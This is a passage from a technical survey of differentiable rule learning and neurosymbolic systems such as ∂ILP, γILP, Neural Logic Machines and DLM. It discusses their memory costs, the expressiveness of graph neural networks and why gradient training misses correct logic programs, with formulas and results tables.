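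Other researchers accept that the labels may not determine which concepts are correct, and try to make the system uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists three such methods, including training a varied group of networks and averaging their predictions. In the example with three pairs, the ideal system would give the seven values of t equal probability. A network that predicts each digit independently can't do this, because mistaking 0 for 1 requires also mistaking 6 for 5. Uncertainty does not recover the correct concepts, but it lets users see that they shouldn't rely on the ones the system learned.

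### Label leakage and the case for trained perception

Labelling the concepts is often the most effective remedy, but a system that needs those labels hasn't learned its symbols from raw data. Critics call it "label leakage" when an experiment meant to show such learning uses these labels. Gao and colleagues trace this criticism to a 2021 paper by Topan, Rolnick and Si on SATNet, a differentiable solver for logical constraints, and apply it to ∂ILP, whose digit classifier learned from labelled digits. It also applies to the experiments with a learned mapping, because the hidden layer came from the same classifier. Evans and Grefenstette had acknowledged this and said they had not yet reached their goal of learning rules and perception together.

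Leakage is not a problem for someone who already has a reliable classifier and wants rules about what it detects. αILP, published by Shindo and colleagues in 2023, starts from such a classifier. As Gao and colleagues describe it, an object-recognition model finds the objects in a picture, and a converter turns its output into atoms. A search then generates the most promising rules, and gradient descent adjusts their weights. Its test cases include Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles that belong to a class if they satisfy a hidden rule.

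When the recognition model is trained first, words such as "red" and "circle" have fixed meanings that rule learning can't change. But the rules can only use concepts that someone has labelled, and learning the rules does not correct the recognition model's mistakes. Those mistakes add up across inputs, so in ∂ILP's less-than task, a classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time gets both digits right in only 96 per cent of pairs.

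### Alternating between search and training

Dai and Muggleton's Meta_abd uses abduction, which means inferring facts that would explain an observation. It needs no labels for individual pictures and does not pass gradients through the rules. Suppose a pair of pictures is labeled 8, the current rule is addition, and the network's best guesses are 2 and 5. At least one guess must be wrong. The most probable pair that adds up to 8 might be 3 and 5, so the network trains on those as if they were the correct labels.

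Meta_abd searches for the rules while its neural network learns to recognize pictures. According to *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (2020), it tries to prove each example from a set of basic predicates. If a proof needs a missing rule, it builds one from a metarule, and if the proof needs a missing fact about a picture, it assumes one. The network's probabilities help rule out unlikely combinations. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, note that Meta_abd can learn recursive programs with invented predicates, and that later researchers made it faster by pretraining it.

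Meta_abd can't learn hard constraints, which forbid certain combinations. NSIL, by Cunnington and colleagues, can represent them because it writes its rules in answer set programming, a more expressive logical language. NSIL alternates between learning rules and training the network. After each round, it gives the rule learner weighted corrective examples, which balance trying new rules against improving the current ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2022) reports that NSIL outperformed Meta_abd and several purely neural systems. The neural systems learned faster, but NSIL was more accurate in the end.

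Replacing gradients with a search adds no information to the labels, so if the labels allow a wrong interpretation of the pictures, abduction may choose it, and the network will then learn it. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts, unless a method deals with what causes them, affect every method of this general kind. Rader and Russo find that systems based on answer set programming mostly work on simple inputs, depend on hand-written background knowledge, and often run out of time on larger problems.

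### Making the whole chain differentiable

One approach trains perception and rules together in a single network. *pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) does this with simple pictures of coloured shapes. An image network computes features for each patch of a picture, an attention layer selects the patches that contain objects, and another small network computes relations between them. The final layers combine these relations into rules.

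Those layers avoid the vanishing gradients of long products by using ordinary weighted sums with a special offset. False is −1 and true is +1, and the output is

    y = tanh( sum over i of w_i·x_i + δ·(max |w_i| − sum |w_i|) )

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With two weights of 1 and δ = 1, the offset is −1. Two true inputs then give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 before tanh, while one true and one false input give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the layer behaves like "and". With δ = −1 it behaves like "or". Training starts with δ near 0, where the layer is an ordinary one with good gradients, and gradually moves δ to 1 or −1.

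The network classified pictures well, often with 1,000 training examples or fewer, but turning its weights into exact rules was much less reliable. On a mixture of tasks with 1,000 examples, this conversion cut accuracy on new shapes from 99 to 55 per cent. Cingillioglu and Russo found that the extracted rules consistently beat guessing only when the network was at least 99 per cent accurate.

Even Cingillioglu and Russo's successful rules are hard to interpret. For the task of recognising a shape between two matching ones, they extracted a rule that was 97 per cent accurate on new shapes, but its predicates have numbers for names. They removed the atoms one at a time to find the most important, then looked at the pairs of objects for which it was true. They found no connection with shape, colour or position, so a reader can follow the rule's logic but can't tell what it describes in the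 pictures.

NeurRL, which Gao and colleagues designed for sequences such as heart recordings, makes its symbols easier to inspect. It cuts a sequence into short pieces, groups similar pieces into clusters, and learns rules about which cluster appears in which part of the sequence. Under one rule for heart recordings, a fall between time points 15 and 25, followed by a rise between 30 and 40, indicates the positive class. When the rule applies, it is right 83 per cent of the time, and it covers 89 per cent of the positive cases. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy was 89 per cent for the network, 84 per cent for the extracted rules, and 86 per cent for an earlier method that learns characteristic pieces of a sequence. NeurRL's rules describe where patterns occur, but not relations between objects.

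### How γILP works

γILP, from 2026, extends the clustering idea to relations between pictures. For the digit tasks, Gao and colleagues replace each number in the facts with pictures of it, so that succ(3,4) becomes *succ* applied to a picture of 3 and a picture of 4. The system never receives the digits' labels. It learns in five steps:

1. A pretrained encoder turns each picture into a vector.
2. A clustering module groups similar vectors around centres, and the nearest centre then stands for the picture.
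3. The system substitutes pictures for the variables of a rule. It takes X and Y from a positive example, or replaces X with another picture to make a negative one, and then chooses pictures for any other variables.
4. For each possible body atom, it checks whether the resulting fact is in the background knowledge. This gives a row of true and false values.
5. The rule network inherited from NeurRL learns rules from these rows, much as DFOL does from its table.

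The clustering step weights each centre by its distance from the picture's vector, using the same formula as ANDRE's softmin but with distances in place of truth values. The weights therefore change smoothly as the vector changes. If two centres are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and the constant in the formula is again 20, their weights are 98 and 2 per cent. The total loss is the rule network's squared error plus λ times a clustering loss, which is small when every picture's vector is close to a centre.

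Step 4 casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' claim that the whole system is fully differentiable. As they define it, the check returns exactly 0 or 1, so it has no useful slope and an error in the label can't be passed back to the clusters. Their tests also suggest this, since they describe training with λ = 0 as training with fixed centres. The clusters seem to move only to fit the pictures better, with the rules then adapting to the clusters. If so, γILP trains perception and rules together but doesn't use mistakes in reasoning to improve perception.

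Kandinsky patterns need a different procedure because nobody supplies relations between the shapes. γILP gives each cluster its own variable and uses placeholder predicates. The atom p(V,R) is true if the picture contains an object from cluster V and one from cluster R. After training, Gao and colleagues show example objects from the two clusters to a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask it how the objects are related.

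In the "two-pair" task, a positive picture contains two pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. γILP learned one rule about two clusters of triangles and another about two clusters of circles. The language model described these rules as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and "same shape (circle) with different colors". Gao and colleagues merged the descriptions into a general rule that a picture is positive if two objects share a shape but differ in colour. This rule covers every positive picture, but it also accepts some negative ones because it does not require the same-colour pair. The idea of "the same shape" came from the language model, since the learned rules specify only that certain clusters appear together.

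### γILP's results and the knowledge built into it

On the digit pictures, γILP learned rules with perfect precision and recall for predecessor, odd, even and less-than. It found only incomplete rules for Fizz and Buzz, which need more variables than it could handle in the time allowed. For comparison, Gao and colleagues gave language models the same pictures with meaningless names for the relations. GPT-5 solved all six tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 failed on some.

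A perfect score does not guarantee a working program, however. For a sequence of digit pictures, γILP's task was to learn which pictures are at odd positions, and one rule scored perfectly on both precision and recall:

    target(X) ← succ(X,Y), before2(X,Y), target(Y)

The rule classifies a picture as a target if the picture two places later shows the next number and is also a target. Like DFOL's "even" program, it works only when the answers for later pictures are already known.

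For Kandinsky patterns, Gao and colleagues used 30 pictures for training and 30 for testing, half of them positive. They ran each experiment ten times and reported the highest accuracy. RIPPER and C4.5 in the table are older methods that learn rules and decision trees, respectively, and both received γILP's clusters.

| Method | Two-pair | At least one red object | At least one triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
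| γILP with a vision transformer | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| γILP with an autoencoder | 64% | 77% | 77% |
| RIPPER on the same clusters | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| C4.5 on the same clusters | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformer alone | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 38% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Reporting the best of ten runs makes the scores look better than they are. Tossing a coin would average about 64 per cent in the best of ten attempts at 30 pictures. On the two-pair task, the autoencoder version does no better than that, and the transformer version beats RIPPER by one or two pictures. On the two easier tasks, the older learners do just as well with the same clusters. Most of the success there probably comes from the encoder and the clustering, although Gao and colleagues argue that γILP's rules are easier to interpret.

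A good deal of knowledge is also still built in. The encoder is pretrained, and the results depend heavily on the choice of encoder. For the Kandinsky patterns, Gao and colleagues cut out the objects by selecting everything that isn't grey. For the digits, they set the number of clusters to ten, one for each digit class. When a rule about two objects has a third variable, they favour pictures that link the first two, much like the chain rules used for knowledge graphs.

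The digit facts contain much of what the missing labels would have provided, because someone had to know what each picture showed to say that one was the successor of another. Once the system has grouped pictures of the same digit, the facts identify each group by its distance from zero, with 3 being three successor steps away. These facts help to prevent the kind of reversal that ∂ILP produced, but they also mean that γILP did not have to discover from the pictures alone that the digits form a sequence.

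## What must a logic give up to become differentiable?

γILP, which could not fully learn Fizz and Buzz, draws objects for a rule's variables at random. The Buzz rule needs six variables, and with ten numbers, only one draw in 100,000 gives the other five the values that make 5 a Buzz number. ∂ILP instead stores every grounding, so the right one is always there, but it runs out of memory quickly. Most of what differentiable systems leave out of logic goes back to this problem.

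### How the memory grows

An ordinary logic interpreter stores only the facts it has derived. Gradient training needs more, because the blend of candidate rules gives many false atoms a value slightly above 0, and those values show which rules to weaken. ∂ILP therefore keeps a number for every ground atom, as well as its lookup table for each rule. According to Evans and Grefenstette, the size of this table is

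    indices per rule = (ground atoms) × (objects)^v × 2

where v is the number of extra variables. Three binary predicates and one extra variable give these figures:

| Objects | Ground atoms | Indices per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 301 | 6,020 |
| 100 | 30,001 | 6,000,200 |
| 1,000 | 3,000,001 | 6,000,002,000 |

The extra atom in each row is always false and fills the empty places in the table. At four bytes per index, a single rule takes 24 gigabytes for 1,000 objects. A second additional variable would multiply that by another thousand.

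About two thirds of the table is padding. The table has a row for every ground atom, but a rule can only derive atoms of its own head predicate, so the rows for the other two predicates are empty. A more compact layout would remove the padding, but its size would still grow with the cube of the number of objects.

Evans and Grefenstette's own analysis counts the numbers that training has to hold, in two parts:

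    conclusions at each step:  2 · n · t · R
    intermediate products:     3 · n · |C| · R

Here n is the number of ground atoms, t the number of inference steps, |C| the number of objects and R the number of rule pairs. Their small problem about chains of links has 33 ground atoms, three steps, four objects and 464 pairs, so the first part is about 92,000 numbers and the second 184,000. With 100 objects, the second part is 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes. This estimate counts the products separately for each pair, although a rule gives the same result in every pair it belongs to. Computing each of the 66 rules once would cut the second part to a seventh of its size, but it would still grow just as fast with the number of objects.

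Nearly all of this memory goes to groundings that don't affect the result. For the numbers 0 to 999, the succ2 rule has a billion groundings, and only 998 of them have a true body. Evans and Grefenstette left out larger ILP datasets such as Mutagenesis and IMDB because they needed too much memory.

### Which restrictions lose something

∂ILP's limits of two atoms per body and two rules per predicate exclude nothing in principle. The ban on naming particular objects in rules is also harmless if a person supplies a background predicate, such as *zero*, for each object that matters.

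That holds for each restriction taken alone. Combined with the limit of two arguments per relation, the two-atom limit does exclude some concepts. An example is belonging to a group of four people who all know one another:

    group(X) ← knows(X,Y), knows(X,Z), knows(X,W),
               knows(Y,Z), knows(Y,W), knows(Z,W)

Splitting this rule would require a helper predicate that relates three people. Without one, each rule can combine only two pairs of people. Any two pairs that satisfy such a rule in a group of four have counterparts in a group of three, so a program that accepts members of the larger group also accepts members of the smaller one.

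The two-argument limit, which ∂ILP imposes only to save memory, also rules out relations such as add(2,3,5). A person can get around this by treating each such fact as an object, linked to its three numbers by binary relations. But this adds an object for every fact, and memory use grows with the number of objects. The workaround also fails for a three-argument relation that the system has to learn, because the rules cannot create new objects.

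Function symbols, which build nested terms such as s(s(0)) or lists of any length, would need infinitely many ground atoms, more than a fixed-size network can represent. Payani and Fekri recover part of this expressiveness in dNL-ILP's sorting task, where rules can refer to the head and tail of a list, but the lists still come from a fixed set of 40, each with at most three elements.

∂ILP has no negation, so adding a fact can never remove a conclusion. It therefore can't define a childless person from the *parent* facts alone, since a new *parent* fact would have to remove the conclusion that someone is childless. dNL-ILP allows negation by giving each rule the value 1 − x as well as x for every atom, which only doubles the number of weights. This works for background facts, whose values are fixed, but is less safe for a predicate that the system is still deriving. At the first step such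 a predicate is false everywhere, so its negation is true everywhere. Any conclusion drawn from that negation stays, because dNL-ILP's usual update never lowers a value. Payani and Fekri offer a different update that replaces old values with new ones, but then each step must derive a conclusion again to keep it.

The network's limit on inference steps matters more for some programs than for others. ∂ILP's program for "less than" includes the rule

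    target(X,Y) ← target(X,Z), target(Z,Y)

which doubles the distance it covers at every step, so ten steps are enough for numbers up to 512 apart. The Fizz program has no such shortcut.

### Keeping the relations and dropping the rules

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, introduces a system (NLM) that can use negation, "for all" and relations with three arguments, but never produces a rule that a person can read.

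An NLM stores each predicate as an array with one number for every combination of objects. Each layer computes new predicates from the previous layer's, using four operations:

- Expansion adds an argument that makes no difference, so parent(X,Y) becomes a relation between X, Y and any Z.
- Reduction removes an argument by taking the maximum over it, for "there is", or the minimum, for "for all".
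- Permutation supplies the arguments in every possible order.
- A small neural network, the same for every combination of objects, computes the new values from the results.

To derive *grandparent* in the family of Ann, Bea and Cal, the first layer expands *parent* to three people and permutes the arguments, so the small network receives both parent(Ann,Bea) and parent(Bea,Cal) for the combination (Ann, Cal, Bea). If the network has learned to act as "and", it outputs a value near 1. The second layer takes the maximum over the third person, so the value of grandparent(Ann,Cal) is also near 1.

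The number of weights does not depend on the number of objects, so a network can train on small problems and then run on larger ones. Dong and colleagues trained NLMs on family trees of 20 people and graphs of 10 nodes. On trees of 100 people and graphs of 50 nodes, the NLMs answered every question correctly. They also learned to rearrange stacks of blocks. They trained with at most 12 blocks and completed every test with 50.

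∂ILP matched these scores on nine of the ten family and graph tasks. It ran out of memory on the tenth, which was to find nodes with exactly two neighbours. It did find nodes with exactly one neighbour, which is surprising because a program without negation cannot express "exactly one" from the edges alone. Presumably it was also given facts about which edges were missing.

NLMs save memory on rules but not on groundings. With m objects, relations of up to B arguments, D layers and C predicates per layer, the computation grows as

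    m^B · D · C²

NLMs don't use a list of candidate rules, so adding predicates takes far fewer resources than in ∂ILP. But a rule like *grandparent* requires B to be 3, and a single three-argument predicate on 1,000 objects takes about a billion numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore expect NLMs to handle fewer than about 1,000 objects.

NLMs also give up recursion. Each layer performs one step of reasoning, and no predicate can depend on itself. The graph tasks stay within this limit because they involve paths of at most six edges, however large the graph is. The perfect scores therefore show that the learned rules extend to more objects, but not that they extend to longer chains of reasoning, which the printed program for "even" can handle.

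### Getting the rules back

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, kept the layers of an NLM and replaced the small neural networks with units that translate directly into logic. In their system, DLM, each new predicate is an "and" or an "or" of, usually, two earlier ones. The "and" version is

    new predicate = (sum over i of w_i · P_i) · (sum over i of v_i · P_i)

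The weights w and the weights v each add up to 1, so each bracket is a weighted average of the available predicates and can narrow down to one of them. The "or" version uses the probabilistic sum in place of the product. Some brackets include negated predicates. Every bracket also includes a constant, which lets a predicate pass to the next layer unchanged.

Zimmer and colleagues give an example with blocks. Block u is on v, and v and w are on the floor. The task is to define a block that has something on top of it, which here is only v. The known predicates are *Top*, which is true of u and w, and *On*. Reduction turns *On* into two properties, "is on something" and "is on everything". With the constant, each bracket has four options, and the right choice is

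    BlockNotTop(X) ← not Top(X), there is a Y such that On(X,Y)

The floor isn't on anything, so the second condition excludes it. Eight weights cover the 16 combinations here. With 100 predicates to choose from, DLM would need 200 weights, whereas weighting each pair, as ∂ILP does, would need 4,950.

After training, a program keeps the option with the highest weight in each bracket and replaces the arithmetic with exact "and" and "or". This is safe only if the weights have settled on one option. Zimmer and colleagues warn that a blend of options can also fit the data perfectly, and then training has no error left to push the weights towards one of them. To encourage a single choice, they add random noise to the choices, gradually sharpen the softmax and randomly switch off parts of the network.

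DLM solved all ten family and graph tasks. On the hardest family task, identifying a maternal great-uncle, seven of ten random starts succeeded, compared with two of ten for NLMs. The extracted formula takes less computation to run than the network because it can skip unused predicates. But each remaining predicate still needs a value for every combination of objects, so the factor m^B remains. The number of layers also remains fixed.

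### How the systems compare

The table also includes Metagol, a learner that searches for rules by filling in metarules. "Labels only" means that a rule can use the target predicate in its body, but the predicate is checked only against the labelled examples, not the rule's own conclusions.

| System | Rule bodies | Most arguments | Recursion | Negation | Invented predicates | A large problem it handled |
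|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | two atoms | 2 | yes | no | yes | family trees of 100 people |
| dNL-ILP | any number of atoms | 3 or more | yes | yes | yes | Cora, 3,079 objects |
| DFORL | any number of atoms | 2 | labels only | no | no | family data, 2,102 people |
| γILP | any number of atoms | 2 | labels only | no | for pictures only | family data, 2,102 people |
| Neural LP | chains | 2 | no | no | no | FB15k-237, 14,541 entities |
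| NLM | none printed | usually 3 | no | yes | yes, hidden in weights | family trees of 100 people |
| DLM | "and" and "or" in layers | usually 3 | no | yes | yes | family trees of 100 people |
| Metagol | set by metarules | 3 or more | yes | no | yes | a robot-waiter task too large for ∂ILP |

The systems that handle the most objects do not invent predicates, or don't need to for that task. For example, dNL-ILP handled thousands of objects on Cora, but when Zimmer and colleagues ran it, it ran out of memory on graphs of 50 nodes and family trees of 100 people. For known predicates and the target, dNL-ILP can store just the atoms that appear in the data. But nobody knows in advance which atoms will matter for an invented predicate, so it may have to store all of them. Payani and Fekri give the same warning about helper predicates when there are many objects.

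Random sampling let Gao and colleagues use γILP on data covering 2,102 people and 12 relations, for which ∂ILP's lookup table would need about 223 billion indices per rule. γILP learned *husband* in 42 seconds and *uncle* in 77, helped by favoring objects that link the other two objects in the rule. It failed on just seven to ten numbers when the rules needed four and six variables, so the number of variables can matter more than the number of objects.

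### What graph neural networks can express

Graph neural networks avoid the array of all combinations. They keep one vector for each object, or node, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the node's neighbours. The computation grows with the number of edges, which is usually far smaller than the number of possible pairs. *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2023) treats NLMs as the general case, in which an edge can join three or more objects and has its own vector.

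Logicians have worked out quite precisely what the cheaper design loses. The relevant language is graded modal logic, which describes one node at a time. Its formulas combine the node's labels using "and", "or", "not" and an operator that means "at least k neighbours satisfy this". *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example

    p1 ∧ ◇≥2 p2

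which holds for a node that has label p1 and at least two neighbours with label p2. Operators can nest, and each level of nesting reaches one edge further from the node.

Barceló and colleagues proved the central result in 2020, and *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) states it in two parts. Every formula of graded modal logic has a graph neural network that computes it. If a graph neural network computes a property that first-order logic can express, graded modal logic can express it too.

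So a graph neural network can't detect triangles, for instance. In a ring of six unlabelled nodes and in two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours. All the vectors start out equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal however many layers there are. A rule with three variables separates the two graphs easily:

    triangle(X) ← edge(X,Y), edge(Y,Z), edge(Z,X)

An NLM with three-argument predicates can compute this rule, at the price of a number for every triple of nodes.

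In other ways these networks can express more than graded modal logic. Because they can add up the vectors of a node's neighbours, they can recognise a node with twice as many neighbours of one label as of another. No formula in the logic can express this, so none can describe such a network exactly. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) shows that the match becomes exact for standard networks that count neighbours only up to a fixed limit. Each of these networks is equivalent to some formula, though the formula may be too long to read.

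Extra input can recover some of the lost expressive power. Neural LP's chain rules could not define full siblings, but if X is marked, it is enough to check that Y's mother and father each have a marked child. The network then has to run separately for each X. Giving every node a unique identifier adds more expressive power, since a network can then recognise a node it has already reached. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) studies networks whose answers do not depend on which node gets which identifier, and uses first-order logic with counting as an upper limit on what some of them can express. All these theorems concern which networks exist, and training may still fail to find them.

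### Storing only what is true

Database engines have long handled rules over millions of facts without listing every grounding. They store the true facts in tables and combine only the rows that match. *XLOG* (Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov, 2026) brings this method to graphics processors and connects it to neural networks.

In tests, XLOG counted triangles in five graphs. The largest had 1.2 million edges, so it had at least 1,096 nodes, and the triangle rule had at least 1.3 billion groundings. XLOG's best method used between 85 megabytes and about 1 gigabyte of memory, while a version that stored the intermediate results used between 3 and 45 gigabytes. Compared with Soufflé, an established engine for such rules, XLOG was slightly slower on the smallest graph and 5.5 times as fast on the largest.

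XLOG also removes some of the limits on the logic. It supports negation, including some programs in which recursion passes through a negation, and a relation with a third argument needs only another column. But it still rejects programs whose terms could grow without bound, and it stops with an error when a table exceeds its fixed capacity.

The triangle results come from the part of XLOG that treats facts as true or false, which does not provide gradients. To train a neural network, XLOG treats the network's outputs as facts with probabilities and turns the program into a circuit that computes the exact probability of an answer and its gradient. This avoids ∂ILP's double counting of evidence, but such circuits can grow exponentially in the worst case. Dubrovin and colleagues report that their exact inference is slower than that of ProbLog2, an older system.

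Sparse storage also suits gradient-based rule learning less well than running a known program, because it relies on most atoms being exactly false. While ∂ILP is still choosing among hundreds of candidate rules, many of those atoms have small positive values. Dropping them to save memory would remove the gradient for any rule that depends on them.

XLOG includes a differentiable rule learner, but in the main video experiment the rules come from a search, and gradients train the perception network. Without any distance labels, that network learned to detect when two people are close together, and it worked as well as a hand-written definition. When Dubrovin and colleagues used the same detector in a search for more complex rules about how events begin and end, cross-validation did not confirm the result.

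## Why does training often miss the right rule?

Gradient descent often fails to find the right program even when every rule it needs is on the list. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP from 200 random starts on each of their 20 tasks and counted a run as a success if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. The success rate was 100 per cent on 11 tasks and above 92 per cent on another four. On the remaining five, it was 70 per cent for *uncle*, 50.5 per cent for finding nodes next to a red node, 48.5 per cent for "even" with a two-argument helper, 14 per cent for Buzz and 10 per cent for Fizz. These rates are based on the network's predictions, so the share of runs that print a correct program may be lower.

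Evans and Grefenstette nevertheless write that ∂ILP solves "even" reliably. They also report a success rate for Buzz of 30 per cent in their text but 14 per cent in their table. With 200 runs, a true rate of 30 per cent would almost never produce a result as low as 14 per cent, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the experiment.

The training settings may also be far from the best. Evans and Grefenstette accepted any settings that solved each of ten tasks in at least one of 20 starts (5 per cent).

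The template also affects whether training finds the right rule. When Purgał and colleagues gave their version of ∂ILP the same generic template for every predicate, the success rate fell from 92.5 per cent to zero for the length of a list, from 96.5 to zero for *grandparent*, and from 100 to zero for deciding whether a node lies on a cycle. They also trained for 2,000 steps instead of 6,000, so the template may not account for the whole drop.

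The number of candidate programs alone does not explain the failures. For "even", the template allows 3 × 38 = 114 pairs of rules for the target and 39 definitions of the helper, or 4,446 programs in total. A computer could check them all one by one, yet gradient descent misses the correct ones in about half its runs.

### Half a program earns no credit

The earlier calculation gave even(2) the value u²v, where u is the probability of the pair containing the zero rule and the recursive rule, and v is the probability of the succ2 rule. It left out all the other candidates, which made the problem look easier than it is.

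Suppose that u and v are both 0.1, so u²v is 0.001, and that some wrong pairs in the same table also derive even(2) and together add 0.1 to its value, making the prediction 0.101. Raising the right pair's weight increases u²v slightly, but softmax then lowers the probabilities of the other pairs, which contribute a hundred times as much. The prediction falls overall, so the slope of the loss with respect to the right pair's weight is about +0.08, compared with −1.8 without the other candidates. A gradient descent step on this positive example therefore lowers the right pair's weight.

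Negative examples penalise wrong pairs that also derive odd numbers, but they favour every pair that leaves the odd numbers false, including pairs that derive nothing. Training can then settle on a blend of pairs. A blend that gives every number from 1 to 10 a value of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 per example. A program that derives only even(0) gets the five odd numbers right but has a very large loss on the five even numbers it misses. The blend therefore has the lower loss, though it is no closer to a working program.

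Evans and Grefenstette attribute such failures to the "spikiness" of the loss. The loss is low in a small region around a correct program, and outside that region its slopes are little help in finding the program.

### Helpers that nothing uses yet

The training examples don't specify what an invented predicate, or helper, should mean, so its definition receives an error signal only through rules that already use it. In the product u²v, where u is the weight on using the helper and v is the weight on its definition, the slope with respect to v is u². This slope is 0.01 when u is 0.1 and zero when no rule uses the helper. The rules also depend on the helper's definition, since a rule that calls a useless helper derives nothing and gains no weight.

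Each further layer of helpers weakens the signal. In the Fizz program, the target calls *pred1* ("three more than"), which calls *pred2* ("two more than"). If their definitions have probabilities w₁ and w₂, the first derivation of target(3) gives it the value

    u² · w₁ · w₂

When every probability is 0.1, the slope with respect to w₂ is 0.001, a tenth of the corresponding slope for "even". The logarithm in the loss compensates for this smaller slope only when no other candidate derives target(3).

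Buzz needs only one helper, just as "even" does, so the number of helpers does not explain why training often misses the rule for Buzz. Its only positive example besides 0 is 5, so only one example rewards the recursive rule. Buzz also has more background relations, which give its helper 265 possible definitions, compared with 39 for the "even" helper, if both helpers have the same template.

The number of arguments a helper takes seems to matter more than the number of helpers. ∂ILP learned "even" in every run when the helper described one number ("odd"), but in only 48.5 per cent of runs when it related two numbers ("two more than"). A one-argument helper has fewer possible definitions, which could explain some of the difference.

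Purgał and colleagues found the same pattern. Their modified system, with 150 generic templates, learned "Y is X + 2" in 99 per cent of runs but "Y is X + 4", which needs only one more predicate, in 4 per cent. It learned divisibility by 5, which needs four predicates, in 61 per cent. They suggest that the hard part is learning to relate two objects through a third, as in succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y). The maximum over Z sends the whole error signal to one value of Z, which may be the wrong one early in training. A program for divisibility can avoid this difficulty by counting in a cycle with one-argument properties such as "leaves remainder 1" and "leaves remainder 2". The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only a few tasks, and they did not test it by replacing the maximum.

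### How the choice of "and" changes the odds

The choice of t-norm determines which atoms in a rule's body receive an error signal. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for each version of ∂ILP, leaving out the eight tasks that every version always solved. The version in the last column keeps the product for "and" but merges old and new conclusions with the maximum instead of the probabilistic sum.

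| Task | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product, merging by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, one-argument helper | 100 | 44 | 52 | 34 |
| Even, two-argument helper | 48.5 | 28 | 6 | 20.5 |
| Fizz | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Buzz | 14 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 59 | 6 | 82 |
| Son | 100 | 94.5 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 61 | 0 | 96.5 |
| Uncle | 70 | 60.5 | 0 | 68 |
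| Adjacent to red | 50.5 | 40 | 1 | 42 |
| Two children | 95 | 74 | 53 | 95 |
| Graph colouring | 94.5 | 81 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Node on a cycle | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The Łukasiewicz results fit the formula for Łukasiewicz conjunction, which gives no gradient when the values of two atoms add up to less than 1. If one atom is a background fact with the value 1, the conjunction equals the other atom's value, so the gradient reaches that atom. The one-argument program for "even" has the body pred1(Y), succ(Y,X), in which *succ* is a background fact, and the Łukasiewicz version succeeds in 52 per cent of runs. The rate drops to 6 per cent for the two-argument program, which has the body even(Y), succ2(Y,X), in which both predicates are still being learned.

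∂ILP repeats an atom when it needs to fill a two-atom body, which makes this worse. In one solution for nodes on a cycle, the body is pred(X,X), pred(X,X). Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the body's value stays at zero until the value of pred(X,X) exceeds 0.5, which may be why no run succeeded.

The product did not lead on Buzz, and with 200 runs per version, chance can be ruled out as the reason. Evans and Grefenstette do not explain this exception, and they write that the product "consistently" did better. The Gödel version uses the minimum, which keeps conjunctions from shrinking, but this should also help with Fizz, where that version did much worse. Van Krieken and colleagues found weaknesses in both operators, and which weakness does more harm seems to depend on the task. Evans and Grefenstette also appear to have used the same training settings throughout, which may have favoured the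 product.

### Many programs with the same meaning

Different sets of rules often derive exactly the same facts. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, by Tiwari and colleagues, illustrates this with three atoms. The atom r0 is known to be true, and the learner can switch on any of three rules:

    a:  r1 ← r0
    b:  r2 ← r0
    c:  r2 ← r1

The eight sets of rules have only four different meanings, where a meaning is the set of facts that forward chaining derives. The sets {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,b,c} all derive both r1 and r2. Rule c on its own derives nothing, so {c} has the same meaning as the empty set.

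The number of duplicates grows quickly. Tiwari and colleagues used a network of 15 Renaissance families in Florence with 20 marriage ties. A mark starts at the Medici and can spread along each tie in either direction, which gives 40 rules to switch on or off. These rules form 2⁴⁰ sets (about 1.1 trillion) with only 4,104 distinct meanings. General rules like those in ∂ILP have duplicates too, but the ratio does not carry over to them because each rule in the Florence example concerns two particular families.

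Duplicates can slow training down by pulling in opposite directions. In the "even" program, the helper could mean "two less than" instead of "two more than", provided the recursive rule reads its arguments in the reverse order. Let a be the probability of the recursive rule with succ2(Y,X), and 1 − a that of the version with succ2(X,Y). Let b be the probability that the helper means "two more than", and 1 − b that it means "two less than". If even(0) is already true, the first derivation gives

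    even(2) = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

When a and b are both 0.5, the value is 0.5 and both slopes are zero. Raising a alone changes nothing, because the helper is as likely to have one meaning as the other. Raising both or lowering both would help. A random start will rarely land exactly on this point, but the slopes are also small near it.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how redundancy affects a learner similar to ∂ILP, with one trainable weight per rule but no templates or invented predicates. They trained it on 150 examples from the Florentine network after flipping some labels at random. They then compared the network's predictions with those of the program made up of every rule whose weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.5. As a benchmark, they chose the single meaning that made the fewest mistakes on the training data. The table shows the percentage of families each one misclassified.

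| Labels flipped | Network's predictions | Printed program | Best single meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 13.8 | 1.6 |

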